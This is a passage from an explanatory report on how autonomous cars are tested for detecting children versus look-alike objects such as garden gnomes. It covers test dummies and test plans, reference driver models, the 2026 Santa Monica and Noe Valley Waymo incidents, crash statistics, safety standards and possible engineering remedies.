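The standard child dummy, which stands upright and is the size of a seven-year-old, is a poor substitute for a toddler or for a child who is crouching, sitting or lying down. With lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart, the dummy shows up as about eight lines of points at 40 metres. A toddler 85 centimetres tall shows up as six, and a child lying in the road as one or two. Costumes and large toys can also hide the outline of a child's body.

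A dummy can also look wrong to the sensors:

- **Radar.** Plastic foam reflects radio waves much more weakly than a human body does, so manufacturers add reflective material. Too much makes the dummy easier to detect than a child. The platform may add a reflection of its own, and stiff limbs don't produce the same pattern of speeds as a running child's.
- **Camera.** The dummy may have a blank face, unusual clothes or visible supports. It also stands perfectly still, while a real child shifts, turns and looks around.
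- **Lidar.** The fabric may reflect more or less laser light than ordinary clothes, which changes the number of points at long range.

These differences can make the test too easy or too hard. To measure their effect, the tester can park the car and record the dummy, then record a child of the same height standing in the same place, with the consent described earlier. If the detector scores the child at 0.80 and the dummy at 0.40, the dummy is harder to detect. The comparison should include several children and outfits, since one child could be unusually easy to detect.

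### Public demonstrations with mannequins

In 2022, the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's driving software, released videos of a Tesla hitting a child-sized mannequin on a track. In another demonstration the group held in Austin, Texas, in 2025, a Tesla passed a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized mannequin. Both demonstrations used a version of the software that requires a human driver to supervise it.

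If the car hits a mannequin in the lane while the software is in control, that is a real failure, regardless of how the software classified the mannequin. A few such collisions are enough to show that the failure can happen.

They don't show how often it happens, because a video may leave out runs in which the car stopped. They also don't show which stage failed, since a car can detect a dummy and still hit it, as a Cruise car did with its mirror. A result for one software version may not apply to the next, or to Tesla's driverless taxis.

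A test with a mannequin beside the path is harder to interpret because a mannequin, like a gnome, won't run into the road. A car that correctly identifies the mannequin and drives past has made no mistake, and might still slow for a real child. Similarly, a video of a car stopping for a mannequin, or even for a real person, doesn't show that it would stop for a crouching toddler.

A demonstration would be much more informative if the organisers published every run, the software version and proof that the software was in control. They should also include runs with an adult dummy and a plain box. If the car hits both of these as well as the child dummy, the problem isn't specific to children.

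### A test plan for the child and the gnome

The plan below is for a dry residential street with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. The gnome is as tall as the child dummy and made of soft foam, with a surface that looks like painted concrete to the camera. Its lidar and radar reflections also need checking against a real gnome's. At the kerb, both objects stand half a metre outside the car's path.

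| Scene | Speed (miles an hour) | Track runs | Pass criterion for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child dummy standing in the lane | 20, 30 | 20 at each speed | No contact |
| Child dummy crouching in the lane | 20, 30 | 20 at each speed | No contact |
| Gnome in the lane | 20, 30 | 20 at each speed | No contact |
| Child dummy standing at the kerb | 30 | 20 | Slows to 30 km/h or less by 15 metres away |
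| Child dummy stepping into the path when the car is 15 metres away | 30 | 20 | No contact |
| Gnome at the kerb | 30 | 20 | Never brakes harder than 3 m/s² and doesn't stop |
| Nothing at the kerb | 30 | 20 | Holds its speed |

The kerb criterion comes from the stopping distance. At 30 km/h, the car needs about 13 metres to stop, so it can still avoid a child who steps out 15 metres ahead. To slow to 30 km/h in time, with braking of 3 m/s² and a one-second delay, it has to start reacting about 47 metres away. At that distance the child is only about 35 pixels tall in the camera image used earlier, so the car may have to slow before it has identified the figure, which the gnome criterion allows for.

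The scene in which the child dummy steps out tests the same decision. A car still travelling at 30 miles an hour when it is 15 metres away will hit the dummy at about 28 miles an hour. This scene needs its own runs, mixed at random with those in which the dummy stays still, so that the car has no advance clue whether the dummy will move.

Before the track days, the tester runs each scene 300 times in simulation, varying the child figures, clothes, gnomes, backgrounds and light. The car should make no contact in the lane scenes and should meet the kerb criterion every time. If it does, its failure rate for that mix of simulated scenes is probably no more than about 1 per cent. The tester then adds ten simulated passes and ten simulated failures (or all the failures, if there are fewer than ten) to the track programme to check whether the simulator predicted the car's behaviour correctly.

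On the track, the tester alternates between the child dummy and the gnome, and changes the dummy's clothes, the position and the time of day between runs. Even so, 20 runs of one scene without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 14 per cent. Most of the evidence about rare failures therefore has to come from the simulator, and the track runs mainly test whether the simulation can be trusted.

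The car fails if it touches a child dummy in these scenes or does not slow for the dummy at the kerb, unless the logs show that the system had correctly identified it as a dummy. In that case, the tester repeats the scene with a more realistic figure. One hard stop for the gnome in 20 runs is acceptable, because a needless stop usually does much less harm than hitting a child. The tester should set these limits before the first run and report every run, including those that a technical fault interrupted.

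## Comparing the car with human drivers and judging the evidence

Under the child-and-gnome test plan, a car fails if it touches a child dummy or makes more than one needless hard stop in 20 runs. One tester chose these limits. Human drivers are never held to similar ones, and most get a licence after a single road test. To judge whether a car's results are good enough, we have to decide what to compare them with.

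### Four possible standards

The least demanding candidate standard is the average human driver. If self-driving cars only matched the average, about as many children would be hurt as now, and anything better would reduce the number. Supporters argue that people die when a somewhat safer car is kept off the road. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones, so a car could meet this standard and still react to a child later than a sober person watching the road.

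A sober, attentive driver is a tougher comparison, and Waymo uses a simulated one.

A car can meet both of these standards and still do more harm to a small group than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 adult and 10 child pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars covering the same miles would injure 20 adults and 15 children. Total injuries would fall by 68 per cent, but injuries to children would rise by half. A third standard therefore requires the car to be no worse than human drivers for any group, such as children or wheelchair users.

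The fourth standard applies to single events and allows no failure that a careful person would have avoided. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) quote an example from a draft of ISO 34502, an international standard on test scenarios. Under that example, the system would have to prevent any accident that a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has similar wording, but applies it to the overall level of safety rather than to each crash.

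A car that avoided nine in ten of the crashes people have, but occasionally drove into a gate in broad daylight, would easily pass the first standard and fail the fourth. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, think it is impractical to beat a model driver in every variation of every scenario, so they compare results over groups of similar scenarios.

For a figure at the kerb, the fourth standard is the most useful because a tester can apply it to a single run. A car that passes a motionless child too fast usually doesn't hit the child, so the mistake rarely appears in crash averages.

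### How a reference driver model works

A reference driver model is a simulated driver that faces the same situation as the car. Waymo calls its model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real driver always performs this well, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

The hardest part is deciding when the simulated driver reacts. Older models use a fixed delay, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprising event. Real drivers react sooner when a danger develops quickly. According to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of research on how road users time their responses, one reference model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than people did in real near misses. A car could brake sooner than a model like that and still brake later than an ordinary driver.

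Waymo's model uses a straight line fitted to data from drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is short for a child who bursts out from behind a van and longer for one who drifts off the kerb. If *a* is 0.4 seconds and *b* is 0.5, both invented values, a ramp-up of 0.4 seconds gives a response time of 0.6 seconds, and a ramp-up of 1.6 seconds gives 1.2 seconds. Lowering *a* makes the model driver quicker in every situation, much like picking a faster group of people. Waymo uses a lower value of *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the car has to beat a quicker model driver when a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

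The model driver then brakes with steadily increasing force, up to a maximum. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares this to a Japanese model in a UN document. Waymo also simulates swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three results. This favours the model, because a person has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out.

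To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver in each group of scenarios. A collision with a child counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 1.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for other pedestrians. Waymo's injury curves do not adjust for age, and the lower threshold for children allows for the greater chance that the lower part of the car will hit them.

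Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the car met the criteria. Pedestrians or cyclists were involved in 48 per cent of the scenarios. Waymo grouped the scenarios by type of conflict and road user, and Kusano and colleagues describe no group that contains only children. The car could therefore do worse than the model with children and still pass, if it did well enough with adults in the same group.

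The model driver reportedly reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it replaced the responding driver in reconstructed fatal crashes. It clearly did better than the people in those crashes, but an attentive model ought to, because fatal crashes are by definition ones that the real drivers failed to avoid.

The method has two limits that matter for the child and the gnome. Kusano and colleagues test only urgent responses to someone else's surprising move, so they don't assess whether the car should have slowed down before anything happened. They also don't vary the appearance of every object, and rely on separate tests of the perception system to conclude that the car performs equally well with different versions of the same kind of object. That conclusion needs checking for cases such as a child in a dinosaur costume.

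Even a count of collisions can mislead. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the car still met the criteria. That decision may well have been right, but it relied on human judgement and went against the collision count.

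### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left and drove north at 17 miles an hour. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle, hurried through the gap in front of it, and crossed into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

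Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. Nobody has suggested that the car mistook her for something else. Waymo also wrote that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the comparison is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a much worse injury.

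The comparison depends heavily on the model driver's response time, which the post doesn't give. If the car and the model driver both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 miles an hour, the car takes about 3.6 metres to slow to 6 miles an hour, and the model driver takes about 1.3 metres to slow to 14. The difference is 2.3 metres, which takes 0.3 seconds to cover at 17 miles an hour. A model driver who reacted 0.1 seconds sooner would have hit her at about 12 miles an hour, and one who reacted 0.3 seconds sooner would have matched the car. The claim is plausible, since computers can react faster than people, but an outsider can't check it without the response time and the recording.

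NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's comparison is for "this same situation", which presumably means that the model driver also approached at 17 miles an hour. If so, the comparison can show whether the car or the model driver reacted better at that speed, but not whether a careful driver would have been going slower.

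A rough calculation suggests that the approach speed mattered a great deal. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, which here is 17² − 6², or 253. The table shows the results for other approach speeds, assuming that braking starts at the same point.

| Approach speed (miles an hour) | Speed at contact (miles an hour) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 19 |
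| 20 | 12 |
| 17 | 6 |
| 15 | Stops just short |

The car would have stopped before reaching her if it had been going less than about 16 miles an hour. The margin is thin and Waymo's speeds are approximate, so this doesn't prove that a car going 15 would have missed her. But a slightly slower car would probably have missed her or barely touched her, while one going 25, the posted limit where the crash happened, would have hit her at 19 or more.

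Waymo compares well with the average driver by the same table. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the company's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, while many drivers don't.

It is less clear whether this car did. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned a corner and could still have been accelerating. If it left the zone at exactly 15 mph, a gentle acceleration of about 0.75 m/s² would have brought it to 17 mph before it had to brake. Its speed log would show whether it broke the limit inside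 the zone.

The accounts also differ on what the car could have anticipated. In NHTSA's opening notice, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes vehicles queuing at a stop sign. Either scene outside a school at 8:30 strongly suggests that a child may appear, and the car had just stopped at the school. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* quotes the police as saying that the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Where she crossed matters for legal blame, but careful drivers slow down near schools because children cross this way.

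Neither agency has published a conclusion. The NTSB released preliminary findings on 3 March but had not stated a probable cause by early September. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November carried by Claims Journal, mentions NHTSA's January investigation but gives no outcome.

On the evidence so far, the car did better than an average driver probably would have, and better than Waymo's attentive driver. It may still have failed the fourth standard, because a careful person might have driven past that queue at 12 miles an hour.

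### Noe Valley, August 2026

When there is no collision, people can disagree about whether there was any danger. On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street with her father in Noe Valley, San Francisco. A Waymo car waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that the father, Ben Fisher, rushed forward with the stroller to put himself between the car and his daughter. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away.

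Fisher believes that she could easily have died. Waymo says that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it. Fisher also said that the car seemed to have detected them and was signaling that it was yielding, but he didn't wait to see whether it would yield.

The distance of 13 feet doesn't settle the argument. A car moving at 10 miles an hour can stop in about 12 feet, with a half-second delay and hard braking, so a car that had only just pulled away might have had more room than it needed. But if it braked because of the stroller, the distance wouldn't show that it would have stopped for a toddler lying on the road. The log would show whether the brake command came before or after the stroller moved into the car's path, and what the system had detected on the ground by then.

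A careful driver also wouldn't normally set off towards a crossing with a toddler on it, even with room to stop. Waymo maintains that the car operated safely. Without the log, this case is weak evidence for either side. But it does include a very small child who is suddenly on the ground, which the standard track tests lack.

### How people drive past children

Comparing the car with human drivers is useful only if we know how people drive around children, and some drive badly. In *Young drivers' perception of adult and child pedestrians in potential street-crossing situations*, Abele, Haustein and Møller (2018) put 65 men aged 18 to 24 in a driving simulator. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a child or an adult stood on the pavement, ran towards a ball on the other side of the road, and stopped two metres into the street. In half the runs, a parked car partly hid the runner.

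Fewer drivers slowed down for the child than for the adult. The difference was clear when the pedestrian was in full view (p = 0.007) and just short of statistical significance when the parked car was in the way (p = 0.059). Drivers were also going faster two seconds before reaching the pedestrian if it was a child, but they left more space for the child when they passed.

The drivers looked at the child as early as at the adult, and their first look at the child lasted longer (1.57 seconds, compared with 1.21 for the adult). So they saw the child, and the failure came afterward, when they decided how fast to drive. A self-driving car fails in the same way when it labels a child correctly but doesn't slow down.

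Abele and colleagues suggest several reasons. The drivers may have worried that a child would take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, or they may not have known how poorly children judge traffic. They also cite earlier research showing that drivers underestimate their own speed when passing children. A 1993 study found that drivers can mistake a small child for an adult farther away, and so think they have more time than they do. A single camera image has the same ambiguity between size and distance. This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the simulator result, because parked cars gave the drivers a sense of scale.

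In the study, the child wore bright clothes and the adult wore grey, so the drivers may have been reacting to the clothing. The study also tested only young men, who are more likely than other drivers to be in crashes with child pedestrians, and nobody was in real danger. Its results therefore can't be assumed to hold for drivers in general.

Even so, it is a reason not to choose "as good as a human" as the standard for children without measuring how humans do. A tester could have drivers of different ages drive simulated versions of the kerb scenes in the test plan, without telling them what the test is about. If only half of them slow to 30 km/h for the motionless child, a car that does so in 60 per cent of runs is better than the average driver but still dangerous. Most people would also recognise the gnome at once and drive past, so the car might do better than they do with the child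 but worse with the gnome.

### What crash records can show

Companies prefer to compare their cars with human drivers by crash rate, because crash rates come from real streets. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. They found that the driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured. Waymo ran the study itself, but companies have to report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the counts.

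The comparison sorts crashes by type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or single vehicle. It gives no separate rate for children, and with so few injuries a separate rate would be very uncertain. Suppose that, at the human rate, four children would be injured over a fleet's mileage. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still injure one child or none about 9 per cent of the time, so a 75 per cent reduction, from four injuries to one, could be due to chance.

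Confirming a very low collision rate takes a great deal of driving. Cruise, whose internal documents on children had leaked in 2023, estimated that its cars would hit a child once in 300 million miles. By the rule of three, they would have to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than that. If they hit one child along the way, they would need about 1.4 billion miles.

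Waymo's Californian fleet drives 33.3 million miles a quarter, so it would take almost seven years to drive 900 million miles. The software would change many times over that period, so the result would be an average over versions no longer in use.

It takes much less driving to cast doubt on such a claim. If the true rate were one in 300 million miles, the chance of hitting a child in the first 10 million miles would be about 3 per cent. One early collision would therefore be a good reason to distrust the estimate, but 10 million miles without one would be very weak evidence for it.

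Miles also differ in how often they bring a car near children. A mile past a school at 8:30 in the morning may bring more encounters with children than a thousand miles on a motorway at night. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. The public copy of Waymo's response doesn't show those counts. With them, an analyst could calculate collisions per school-zone trip, which is far closer to the risk parents care about than collisions per mile.

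KQED describes the Santa Monica incident as the second contact between a Waymo car and a child in federal records. It also reports that in November 2025 a car in Scottsdale, Arizona, came to rest on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. If that was the first contact, only one of the two involved a child crossing the road, so it makes little sense to add them together.

Crash counts leave out dangerous behaviour that ends without contact. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, according to Claims Journal. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, without hitting the student.

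Recordings of how the cars behave would give an answer sooner than crashes do. A company could find every time one of its cars passed a visible child who was within a metre of the kerb, and report how often the car had slowed enough to stop if the child had stepped out. If a fleet had 100,000 such encounters and slowed enough in all of them, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000, provided the encounters were reasonably independent. The company couldn't rely only on its own detector to find these encounters, because that would leave out the children the detector missed. People would have to check a random sample of the recordings.

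### What safety standards ask of the evidence

None of the main safety standards sets a maximum miss rate for children. They specify what a company should examine and justify, but leave most of the numbers to the company, its assessors or a regulator.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A typical case is a detector that works as designed but labels a costumed child as background. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. The company has to test the known hazardous ones, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk meets a criterion it has set and justified. The costumed child becomes a known scenario once somebody thinks of it, which is a good reason to choose odd test objects.

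Even a company with more than ten years of road testing, such as Waymo, can miss scenarios. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over, and found that their set of scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. They then added new scenarios.

**UL 4600**, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Koopman, whose work on edge cases came up earlier, led the drafting of the original. Suppose a company claims that its car slows for children at the kerb and cites 300 simulated runs and 20 track runs. The company must also argue that the simulator predicts what happens on the track, that the dummy is a fair substitute for a child, and that the children in the test resemble those the car will meet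 on the street. An independent assessor can challenge any of these steps.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence. It calls for safety requirements for the training and test data as well as the finished network, so a company should be able to say how many crouching children its data contains and why that number is enough. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must review later.

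These three documents aren't laws, but the **UN regulation on automated driving systems** would be binding in countries that apply it. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules had planned to vote on it in June 2026, so a company should check the adopted text and the date it takes effect in each country. The draft combined a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests, and monitoring of cars in use. It also used a competent and careful human driver as a standard, so regulators will have to decide, as in Santa Monica, how fast such a driver would pass a line of cars outside a school.

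## Reducing the failure and checking the repair

A company that finds a failure can reduce it with more training examples, detection without labels, extra sensors, a second opinion on doubtful labels, or lower speeds. Each acts on a different part of the driving system. Several of these reduce misses but cause more false alarms, so a tester has to measure misses and false alarms before and after the change.

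### More examples of rare objects

If a detector misses crouching children, the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. Engineers can look for examples in the fleet's recordings, for example by searching for small objects that the detector kept reclassifying as the car approached. They can also make synthetic examples by rendering a 3D figure, pasting a photographed one into a street scene, or using an image generator.

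Adding training pictures of children reduces misses, while adding pictures of gnomes reduces false alarms. If engineers add only children, the detector may learn that any small figure on a lawn is a child, and the car will brake for more gnomes. Similarly, if every synthetic figure is a child, the network may learn that a slightly artificial look means "child", which is the same kind of shortcut as in the star-and-moon experiment. Engineers can remove that clue by adding synthetic gnomes and empty synthetic lawns made the same way.

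The additions also distort the detector's probabilities. Suppose half the small kerbside figures in the new training data are children, but on real streets only one in 50 is. Engineers can correct for this using odds, meaning the probability that the figure is a child divided by the probability that it isn't:

corrected odds = detector's odds × (street odds / training odds)

If the detector gives a figure a 0.5 probability of being a child, the odds are 1. The training odds are also 1 and the street odds are 1/49, so the corrected odds are 1/49, a probability of 0.02. With the costs used earlier, the car should slow gently at 0.02 and brake hard at 0.5, so without the correction it would brake hard for many ornaments.

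To test this remedy, engineers can train four versions of the detector: one on the original data, one with real examples added, one with synthetic examples added, and one with both. They run all four on real pictures of children and ornaments that they left out of the training data. If the synthetic examples improve accuracy only on other synthetic pictures, the detector has learned how children look in the simulator.

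The main drawback is the work of finding and labelling the examples, and the benefit may be narrow. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 equally rare kinds of object, adding examples of 100 kinds covers 1 per cent of the encounters, unless what the network learns about one kind carries over to others.

### Detecting occupied space

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that something solid fills each one. It does not record what the object is. The software raises a cell's probability when a lidar pulse bounces back from that cell and lowers it when a pulse passes through.

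Suppose a cell starts with an occupancy probability of 0.5, or odds of 1, and each returning pulse multiplies the odds by 7/3. After three returns the odds are about 12.7, a probability of 0.93. This calculation treats the returns as independent evidence, but three returns from one cloud of steam are not independent, so it would give the steam the same high probability as a solid gnome.

Newer systems use a neural network to estimate which cells of a grid around the car are occupied, in some cases from cameras alone. The network doesn't choose from a list of categories, but it learned from examples, so it may leave out an object unlike the ones it was trained on.

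This remedy reduces missed detections in the car's path but barely helps with a figure at the kerb, where the car must classify the object. It also doesn't fix faults in the planner, such as any that contributed to Waymo's collision with the pole in Phoenix.

Besides causing false alarms, this approach takes more computing, especially with small cells. An area 80 metres square and 4 metres high contains 400,000 cells if each is 40 centimetres wide, and 3.2 million if each is 20. With the larger cells, a child lying in the road may fill only the bottom layer, where the software also has to separate objects from the road surface. If a child is standing just outside the lane, a large cell that contains part of the child can extend over the lane's edge and make the lane look blocked.

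A tester should therefore put low objects in the lane (a dummy lying down, a gnome on its side) and measure how far away the car is when the grid first marks them as solid. The tester should also include steam, spray, blown leaves and plastic bags, and count how often the car brakes for them.

### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar as well

The best argument for Tesla's camera-only approach is that people drive mostly by sight, so the light reaching a car must carry enough information to drive on. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, so the company gets far more recordings of rare objects. And a child differs from a gnome in face, clothing and posture, which at a distance cameras capture much better than lidar.

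The argument against using only cameras is that they share the same weaknesses, so glare or darkness can affect every camera on the car at once. A camera system may also misjudge the distance of an object unlike anything in its training data. The comparison with people shows only that a human brain can drive by sight, and human drivers also hit children.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. To use invented figures, suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of the children in the lane and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of empty stretches, and that their errors are independent.

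| The car brakes if | Misses per 10,000 children | False alarms per 10,000 empty stretches |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports something | 100 | 10 |
| Either sensor reports something | 1 | 20 |
| Both sensors report something | 199 | 0.01 |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly doubles the misses, so a car with two sensors can be more likely to miss a child than a car with one. The second row's figure of one miss is too low, because a child lying in the road at night is hard for both sensors to detect. If lidar misses 20 per cent of the children that the camera misses, both sensors miss 20 children instead of 1.

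Extra sensors don't fix a planner either. One of the models in Fail2Drive had lidar and still drove into a solid wall with a road printed on it.

The case for adding lidar is stronger for a small solid object in the lane than for one at the kerb, because at the kerb the cameras still have to tell a child from a gnome of the same height.

Crash counts for Waymo and Tesla can't settle whether adding lidar to cameras helps, because the two companies also differ in software, streets and human supervision. A company that already uses both sensors could test this directly by training a second version of its system without lidar and running both versions through the same scenes, including night, low sun and a child on the ground. Switching lidar off in the existing system would be unfair to cameras, since a network that learned to rely on lidar may do badly without it.

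### A second opinion on a doubtful label

When the detector classifies the figure at the kerb with low confidence, the driving system can pass the image to a slower model with broader knowledge of the world, such as a vision-language model. That model might use the same clues from the surroundings as a human driver. This could reduce either error, depending on which of the model's answers the car acts on.

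Suppose the first detector estimates a 0.02 probability that the object is a child, so the car is slowing gently. The second model labels 95 per cent of gnomes "ornament" and 95 per cent of children "child", and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If the label is "child", the probability rises to 0.28 and the car should brake hard. If the label is "ornament", the probability falls to 0.0011, just below the threshold of 0.00125, and the car can return to its normal speed.

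That second result holds only if the model rarely mistakes children for ornaments. If it calls 15 per cent of children "ornament", perhaps because some are in costume, the probability that an object it calls "ornament" is a child is 0.0032, and the car should keep slowing. It is safer to let the second model make the car more cautious immediately, but to let it cancel that caution only after tests on costumed and crouching children have shown how often it is wrong.

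The second model also takes time to answer, so the car should slow down while it waits. A tester can compare the car with and without the second model in matched scenes, including the real delay, and reword the question to see whether the answers stay the same.

Written rules can also correct a detector. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with rules based on the behaviour of other cars. If two or more vehicles change lanes at about the same place within 20 seconds, and no nearby junction explains it, the program infers that something is blocking the lane, even if the camera network has found nothing. It uses similar rules to infer a red light from crossing traffic or from a stopped car in front.

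In recordings from the CARLA simulator, the rules raised the accuracy of red-light detection by 5 to 56 percentage points. The rules were right about 70 to 95 per cent of the time, and the program always used their answer when it differed from the network's, so it must sometimes have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The network alone was right about stopped vehicles blocking the road in 23 to 93 per cent of frames, and the combined system was right in all of them. But every frame contained an obstruction, and the other cars always changed lanes around it. A program that always output "obstacle" would also have scored 100 per cent, so this experiment can't measure false alarms.

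The test with animals is more informative. The network had not been trained on animals and found none. Kimbrell and colleagues ran the rules only when the network's measure of unfamiliarity was high. The system then found some of the animals, though only 29 per cent in one simulated town and 33 per cent in another, and it raised no false alarms. Animals appeared in 6 or 7 per cent of frames, so it had many chances to raise one.

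These rules would rarely help with the figure at the kerb. Other drivers don't change lanes for a child who is standing still, and on a quiet residential street there may be no other drivers.

### Slowing down where children are likely

A car can also slow down without detecting a child, because the location and time of day are often enough to justify it. Outside the school in Santa Monica, both were reasons to drive slowly before the girl came into view.

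A car that passes 200 metres of school frontage at 20 miles an hour instead of 30 takes about 7 seconds longer. By the earlier formula, its stopping distance falls from 26 metres to 14.5 on a dry road, and from 51 to 25.5 on a wet one. On the dry road, the slower car can just stop for a child who steps out 15 metres ahead.

This reduces the harm from every kind of miss, including children hidden behind a van and children the detector mistakes for ornaments. The car doesn't have to decide whether an object is a gnome, so the measure causes no sudden braking. The drawbacks are the extra time and some impatience from drivers behind the car.

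Its weakness is that children also live on streets with no school. It can also fail at the edge of a zone. The car in Santa Monica hit the girl just past the end of a low-speed zone, so a rule that followed the posted zone exactly would have let the car speed up just before the collision. A better rule would combine the map with what the car detects, such as a crossing guard or a line of cars letting children out. Engineers can test it on the same street at 8:30 on a school day and at midnight, with and without a child hidden behind a parked car, and check the car's speed and the added journey time.

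According to Education Week (2026), school districts in Atlanta and Austin went further and asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA asked whether the company had stopped or planned to stop running at those times (Topka, 2025). Keeping the cars away would prevent them from hitting a child there, but some of their passengers would ride with human drivers instead, who also pass schools too fast.

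### What false alarms cost

A car that brakes for every small object would pass any test that counts only misses. But it would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger, and real cars have stopped for the wrong thing.

OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records that video maker Jason Carr got Waymo's cars to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. He first stepped out from behind parked cars, so the car may have stopped because a man was entering the road. According to CarScoops, the car still stopped when he repeated the test from the pavement. That makes the shirt a more likely cause, but a matched pair of tests, with Carr standing in the same place in the stop-sign shirt and then in a plain one, would have been better evidence.

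A 2026 story about a bus advertisement is harder to verify. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* reports that John McDermid, a software expert at York, described a driverless car making an emergency stop for life-size actors pictured on the side of a bus. The headline names Waymo, but McDermid named no company and gave no date. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which credits The Telegraph, doesn't name the maker either. The advertised film came out in 2015, so the incident may be much older than the story. The earlier example of cyclists on the back of a van makes the story plausible, but it isn't evidence about Waymo's current cars.

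Other false alarms come from the planner rather than from wrong labels. Bell, writing for the University of California, Irvine, describes research by Ziwen Wan and colleagues in which ordinary objects beside a clear road made open-source driving software stop permanently. The planner was too cautious about objects that weren't in the way, so labelling them correctly wouldn't necessarily have got the car moving again.

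False alarms are also a security problem, because the car can't tell whether someone left an object by the road deliberately. Other researchers have shown that a driver-assistance system can mistake a projected image of a person for a real one and brake, even in a car with radar. A second sensor doesn't help if the software brakes based on the camera alone. One defence is to check separately whether the object's lighting, surroundings, surface and depth fit a real person. Engineers should test such a check on real children in unusual light and unusual places, because it can also reject real people.

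Needless hard braking is most dangerous when someone is following closely. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 miles an hour, 13.4 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² and the driver behind brakes equally hard after reacting, the second car hits the first at about 22 miles an hour. If the front car instead slows gently to 30 km/h (about 19 miles an hour) and the driver behind does the same after reacting, the gap shrinks by 7.6 metres and the cars don't collide.

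A tram ran into a self-driving bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, on 25 May 2026, the bus's first day with passengers. The bus had braked, according to Gulf Today's *Self driving bus in Sweden crashes with tram on first day* (2026), and nobody was hurt. Its manufacturer, Karsan, told Sustainable Bus that the driving system had "functioned as designed". Magyarbusz.info (2026) reports that the Swedish transport agency later revoked the trial's permit, though not solely because of the collision. Without the logs we can't tell whether the bus had a good reason to brake, so the case is evidence that automated vehicles get hit from behind, but it is weak evidence about false alarms.

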